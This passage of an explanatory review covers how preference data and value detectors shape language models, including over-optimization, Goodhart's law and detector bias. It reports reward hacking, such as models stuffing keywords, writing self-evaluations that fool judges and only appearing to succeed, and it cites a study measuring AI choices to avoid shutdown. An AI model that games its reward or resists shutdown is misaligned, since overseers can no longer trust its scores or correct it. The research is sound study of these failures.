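Both versions contain the same answers, so counting the values in each would give identical results. Yet the DPO models moved in opposite directions. This is the clearest evidence that an audit of preference data has to compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones. The results also depend on the algorithm and its settings. For example, PPO changed the model's stances more when the penalty was weaker.

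The value gap explains the results for DPO better than those for the other algorithms. On climate action, SimPO raised support by 0.27 with ordinary UltraFeedback data and by 0.24 with the synthetic pairs, apparently for the same model. PPO raised it by 0.20 with UltraFeedback and by 0.05 with the synthetic pairs. Both UltraFeedback increases exceed the 0.15 rise in support for immigration after training on Alpaca, so "little or no drift" understates the change on some topics.

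Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 real LMArena pairs where an unsafe answer had beaten a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. When trained on the swapped data, it picked the safe answer in 46.2% of cases, with no clear loss on other tasks. The votes for unsafe answers were therefore a cause of the reward model's poor performance on safety. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model.

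Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made a controlled change to pretraining text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI. In two versions, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly, which made up about 1% of the training text. The models then had to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. Some of the questions had matching synthetic documents and others didn't. The table gives the share of harmful choices:

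| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Here, 1% of the text had a large effect, though an auditor who only counted topics might have dismissed it as negligible. After later training on the same example answers and preference data, the model whose pretraining included text about good behaviour still made far fewer harmful choices than the unchanged model (9% against 34%, with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour). But the model whose pretraining included text about bad behaviour also made fewer than the unchanged model, the opposite of what an auditor would have predicted from the pretraining text alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training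 to remove.

The same preference data can also have different effects on different models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. They then had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. On a validated word list, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 preference pairs, this gap narrowed early in training but never closed. About 100,000 pairs largely overcame it, though reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two with that much data. Most of these tests used one-word answers, so the differences in full replies could be larger or smaller.

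An auditor who finds a worrying preference in a dataset can test its effect by training two copies of a small model, one on the original data and one on the data with the suspect pairs removed or relabelled. Both copies should match the developer's model family and training algorithm. If the developer adds more training afterwards, the test should include it too. Once all training is finished, the auditor should compare the two models' answers to the same questions.

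## What happens when a model is trained or selected to satisfy a value detector

When an audit finds too little care in a chatbot's replies, the developers may use the detector that found the problem to fix it, which makes the replies depend on the detector's scores. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the worst case, called over-optimization, the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

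A detector can become a target in several ways:

- Developers can use its score as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
- They can use it to filter training data, removing the documents it marks or keeping only those.
- They can have the model write several answers to each request and send the user the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling.
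- They can compare several versions of a model and release the one with the best value profile, perhaps without thinking of this as optimization. Anthropic has proposed using value profiles to evaluate and steer its models.

Developers can also optimize the prompt. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using a value score as the target for programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, a labelling model rates each of the 19 Schwartz values 0, 0.5 or 1 for relevance to a request. The system multiplies each rating by the user's questionnaire score for that value to decide which values the reply should reflect. The same model also annotated the study's scenarios, so if it misreads a kind of situation, the mistake can affect both the annotations and the replies.

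Even simple selection can make a detector's counts useless. The care detector in the earlier example missed 7.2% of the texts that expressed care and wrongly marked 35.8% of the others as caring. Suppose each answer a chatbot writes has a 10% chance of expressing care, and the developer has the chatbot retry until the detector marks an answer as caring. The measured rate of care would be 100%, but only 22% of the final answers would express it. Correcting the 100% with the detector's error rates would give an impossible 113%, because those rates apply to unselected answers.

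### The best of 100 answers

Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. In the simplest case,

score = value + error

Here "value" is how strongly an answer actually expresses care, for example, and "error" is everything else that affects the score. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 on average.

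Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

With equal variances, half of the chosen answer's score comes from its value, which is about 1.77, and the other half is error that happened to favour it. That is still better than a random answer, which would have a value of 0 on average, but selecting with a perfect detector would have given a value of 2.51. If the variance of the error were four times that of the value, the highest-scoring answer would score 5.61 and have a value of only 1.12.

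In this model, choosing from more answers always improves the result, though by less than the score suggests. That changes if a few answers fool the detector badly. Suppose 1% of the answers contain phrases that make them outscore every ordinary answer, and that their true value is 1 below average:

| Answers to choose from | Top score, simple case | True value, simple case | True value if 1% of answers fool the detector |
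|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.00 |

If 1% of answers are misleading, a set of ten has a 90% chance of containing none of them, but a set of 100 has only a 37% chance. An accuracy test on 200 random answers would include about two misleading ones, which would barely affect the result.

Training can do more damage than selection. Best-of-n sampling can only pick answers that the model already writes occasionally, but training can make a kind of answer that was once extremely rare the model's usual one. Nobody will have tested the detector on such text, and detectors tend to do worse on unfamiliar text. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers are usually better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model will then write answers far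 longer than any in those data.

### How the true score rises and then falls

To measure this effect cheaply, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and scored its answers with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score continued to rise.

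For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed this curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers differs from the original. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimization reduces it. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

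Larger reward models and more labelled pairs both reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference pairs, such as DPO, so the problem also occurs without a separate reward model.

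In a newer version of the experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their answer is that the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

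where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no further gain, and it may do harm. Extra data help only slowly. If every comparison is relevant to the request, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

These results concern general preferences, so their numbers don't apply to value detectors. They are still a warning, because researchers often train value detectors on only a few thousand labelled texts, and some values have very few examples. Both experiments also use a model's judgements as the truth, so they leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

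### What happened with toxicity scores

Toxicity classifiers provide older evidence that includes human judgements. Like value detectors, they look for a socially loaded quality that annotators often disagree about.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried several ways to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. In one, they removed training documents that scored high on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. In another, they generated up to four continuations of a prompt and kept one that a separate classifier scored as low in toxicity. For ordinary prompts, the original model had a 44% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, by Perspective's scores. Combining the two methods reduced this to 1%.

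People also rated the filtered models' text as less toxic on average, so optimizing the score achieved much of what the researchers wanted. But the remaining high scores became unreliable. After the strongest measures, human raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false positives. Among the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

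Part of this increase would occur even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, because false positives make up a larger share of the text it flags as toxic text becomes rarer. The increase therefore doesn't prove that the model had learned to exploit the classifier, but it means that reducing the score further might mostly remove harmless text.

The scores also gave a misleading comparison between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, the chance of a toxic continuation, by Perspective's scores, was 22% for tweets in African-American English and 14% for tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both (0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04).

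Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text in general. Its predictions worsened more for text about women than for text about men, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups compared, they worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted that text best.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with four methods of detoxifying GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger settings widened such gaps. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as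 on White-aligned English, but with one method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

Crowd workers rated the models' continuations less toxic than the original GPT-2's, but often less fluent and less relevant to the prompt, especially when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so the classifiers learned to associate both the dialect and the names of these groups with toxicity.

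A value detector with misleading associations could cause similar damage. A model trained to lower its sanctity score on a word list that includes "disease" might avoid talking about illness. When training raises a score instead, the model learns to produce the detector's false positives and to avoid expressing the value in ways the detector misses. For example, a reward based on care words would favour a reply that talks about compassion over one that tells a tired nurse to go home.

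### Steering with a moral classifier

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a moral classifier to steer programs that played 25 text adventure games. Annotators had spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and rating the severity of each morally significant action from 1 to 3. These ratings let the researchers measure the harm a program did to others in the games without relying on the classifier.

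The classifier read each possible action as a short sentence beginning with "I". If the action's immorality score passed a threshold, the program subtracted a large penalty from its estimate of how useful the action was, which in effect banned it. Average harm fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, while progress in the games stayed about the same. The paper's text gives a reduction of 64%, which doesn't match its table. Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games, but one game, *Starcross*, accounts for almost a third of the total reduction.

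When the program used the annotators' labels instead of the classifier, harm fell to 0.13. Most of the harm that remained with the classifier was therefore due to its mistakes. The classifier was only 63.4% accurate on a difficult set of moral questions. Using it to reduce the reward for bad actions, instead of banning them, left harm at 2.15.

So an inaccurate moral classifier can improve behaviour, at least when a program picks from a list of possible actions. These programs had few ways to exploit the classifier's errors, because a separate language model suggested the actions. A chatbot that writes its own answers has many more, because it can vary its wording almost without limit.

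### Rewarding a model for its values

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, proposed using Schwartz values directly as a reward. They collected 5,000 language model answers to questions that might provoke harmful replies. GPT-4 labelled each answer with people's help, as supporting (+1), opposing (−1) or having no connection with (0) each of the ten values. A model trained on these labels, the evaluator, turns a new answer into a list of ten such numbers. Training would then reduce the distance between this list and a target list:

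distance = √[Σ (answer's label − target label)²]

In one of their examples, someone asks what a hitman costs. One model warns that this is illegal and suggests help for anyone in danger, which is labelled +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. Another model gives a price range, which is labelled +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security. Suppose the target is +1 for conformity, security, benevolence and universalism and 0 for the rest. The warning is 1 away from this target and the price range is 3.3 away, so the reward would correctly favour the warning.

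Adding "every human life has equal worth" to the warning could close the remaining gap, since the sentence would probably count as universalism. A bigger problem would arise if developers applied the same target to every request. A recipe for tomato soup expresses none of the four values, so it would be at a distance of 2 from the target. The model could earn more reward by adding remarks about safety, neighbours who value tradition and the welfare of humanity. The system in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* avoids this by not steering responses to requests that don't involve values.

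The evaluator would also have been an unreliable reward. Of the five versions tested, the one based on Llama 2 had the highest overall accuracy, 83.2%, but it was only 63.0% accurate for benevolence. The five versions' accuracy for benevolence ranged from 54.9% to 68.6%. All five were over 93% accurate for hedonism and stimulation, but these values are rare in the data, so always answering "no connection" would probably do almost as well.

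Yao and colleagues also ran the evaluator on new answers from five chat models. Its safety ranking of the models was similar to those from a general reward model and ChatGPT. But nobody had trained the chat models to score well on the evaluator, so the result can't show whether it would still work if someone did.

Ye and colleagues trained a model to satisfy a value detector. They extended BaseAlign, an algorithm that uses a Schwartz value evaluator, to work with any list of values. The reward came from Generative Psychometrics for Values, their method for scoring values in free text. They estimated the target from about 16,000 preference pairs instead of setting it by hand. Their changes made the trained model less harmful and only slightly less helpful. This is better evidence than a higher value score would be, because the reward didn't measure harmfulness or helpfulness directly. It still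 doesn't show whether people would find the intended values in the model's answers.

### Value words without different advice

Nobody seems to have shown over-optimization for a detector of moral foundations or Schwartz values in particular. The closest experiment used a word list. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained a small Qwen3 model to follow one of three ethical theories when choosing between two actions in a dilemma. The reward had two parts:

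- **The choice:** +3 if it fitted the theory, −1 if it didn't and −3 if it was unclear.
- **The reasoning:** +0.3 for each word from a list of the theory's typical vocabulary, up to a maximum of 2.

The cap was meant to stop the model from using the right words while making the wrong choice. A wrong choice earns at most 1, however many keywords it includes, while a right choice earns 3 even without any. Without the cap, 14 keywords would be enough for a wrong choice to earn more than a right choice with none.

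The model's choices did change on 50 dilemmas kept out of training. The scores for the three theories add up to 1. Training towards utilitarianism raised that theory's score from 0.21 to 0.96, and training towards duty-based ethics raised its score from 0.21 to 0.66. Training towards virtue ethics didn't raise its score. These figures are somewhat inflated, because An and Du report the best score the model reached on these 50 dilemmas at any point in training. The score for duty-based ethics peaked halfway through and then declined.

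The experiment can't show whether the cap was needed, because An and Du didn't train a model without it. Some pressure to add keywords remains even with the cap, because the training algorithm compares four answers to the same dilemma. If all four make the same choice, only the keywords determine which answers get higher rewards.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a prompt to improve its score from a language model used as a judge. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords in the explanations for answers, and the program changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock introduction full of those words. The score improved, although the introduction added nothing of substance.

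Similar problems occur when developers train a model on a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns a high measured reward while undermining or bypassing the real goal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term to the simple model of a score:

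judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias covers features that the judge consistently scores higher, such as length, flattery or self-praise. A model can learn to produce these features because the judge rewards them predictably, whereas noise raises the scores of different answers at random. In this account, reward hacking occurs when the bias part of the score grows during training.

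A value detector could be biased toward explicit value words. Suppose a chatbot used to tell the tired nurse, "Cover tonight's shift, then ask your manager for the weekend off." After being trained to score higher on care, it might say, "Your wellbeing matters deeply, and so does that of everyone who relies on you. With compassion for yourself and others, cover tonight's shift, then ask your manager for the weekend off." The care score would go up even though the advice was the same.

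Many annotators would agree that the new reply expresses care. The developers wanted the chatbot to give weight to the nurse's exhaustion, and training could fail to achieve this even if the detector is right about the text. To find this failure, the developers would have to compare the chatbot's advice before and after training, for instance by checking how often it tells exhausted people to rest, because comparing detector labels with human labels would not reveal it. They could also look for the same value phrases in replies to unrelated requests.

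### Keeping a detector usable

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to check the judge used in training against a stronger judge from another model family that is kept out of training. Every 20 training steps, the researchers use both judges to grade the model's answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions. They track the difference between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. A growing difference is a better warning sign than a large one, because a judge that is always slightly too generous shifts its scores by the same amount throughout.

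This check works only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. In the example with 100 answers, suppose half of the error variance comes from mistakes that a second detector shares, such as counting sympathetic phrases as care. The chosen answer still scores 3.55 on the first detector and has a true value of 1.77. The second detector would give it 2.66 on average, so the auditor would find only half of the overstatement. If developers keep choosing the version that the second detector scores highest, that detector becomes a target too.

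Labels from before training can't show how the detector performs on the new text. People need to label answers from the final model without knowing which version wrote them. Prediction-powered inference and similar methods still work if they use a new random sample of those answers. A judge that looks well tested can still do worse on a wider sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 software directories exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

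Developers can also retrain the detector on fresh labels during optimization. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, splitting the optimization into k rounds with a new reward model for each would add β × d × log k to the true score. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also implies that retraining helps with the errors that appear on unfamiliar text but not with ordinary noise, which would continue to inflate the selected answers' scores.

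People can be fooled as well. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. A chatbot could learn to sound caring to annotators in the same way, which is another reason to test its choices.

Averaging the scores of several detectors helps more when they make different errors. With four equally good detectors whose errors are independent, averaging would raise the true value of the top-scoring answer out of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24. If half of each detector's error variance is shared with the others, it would rise only to 1.97, and adding more such detectors could not raise it above 2.05. Detectors trained on the same annotators' labels are likely to share many errors. A word list, a trained classifier and a labelling model should share fewer, though all three might overrate explicit value words.

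*RubricArmor* (2026) reviews related methods for rubrics, including one that randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so the model doesn't keep optimizing against the same list. Its own method repairs faulty criteria before training starts. For a value detector, a repair might specify that sympathetic phrases count as care only if the advice also takes the person's needs into account.

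Developers can limit optimization by choosing from ten answers instead of 1,000, stopping training early or penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't improve the score at a given distance from the starting point, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. In the 2024 study of direct methods, correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

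Knowing when to stop is harder. Ye and colleagues ended training when the reward levelled off, which saves computing time but offers little protection, because the true score can peak while the reward is still rising. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, that means the number of candidate answers can grow roughly in proportion to the data. Their theory doesn't give an exact limit for a particular detector, and it assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve.

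A more direct method is to save the model at several points in training, have people label a few hundred answers from each version, and test each version's choices. The developers can then keep the version that does best on these checks, even if a later one scores higher on the detector. Because they used those labels to choose a version, the rates in any published audit should come from a new sample.
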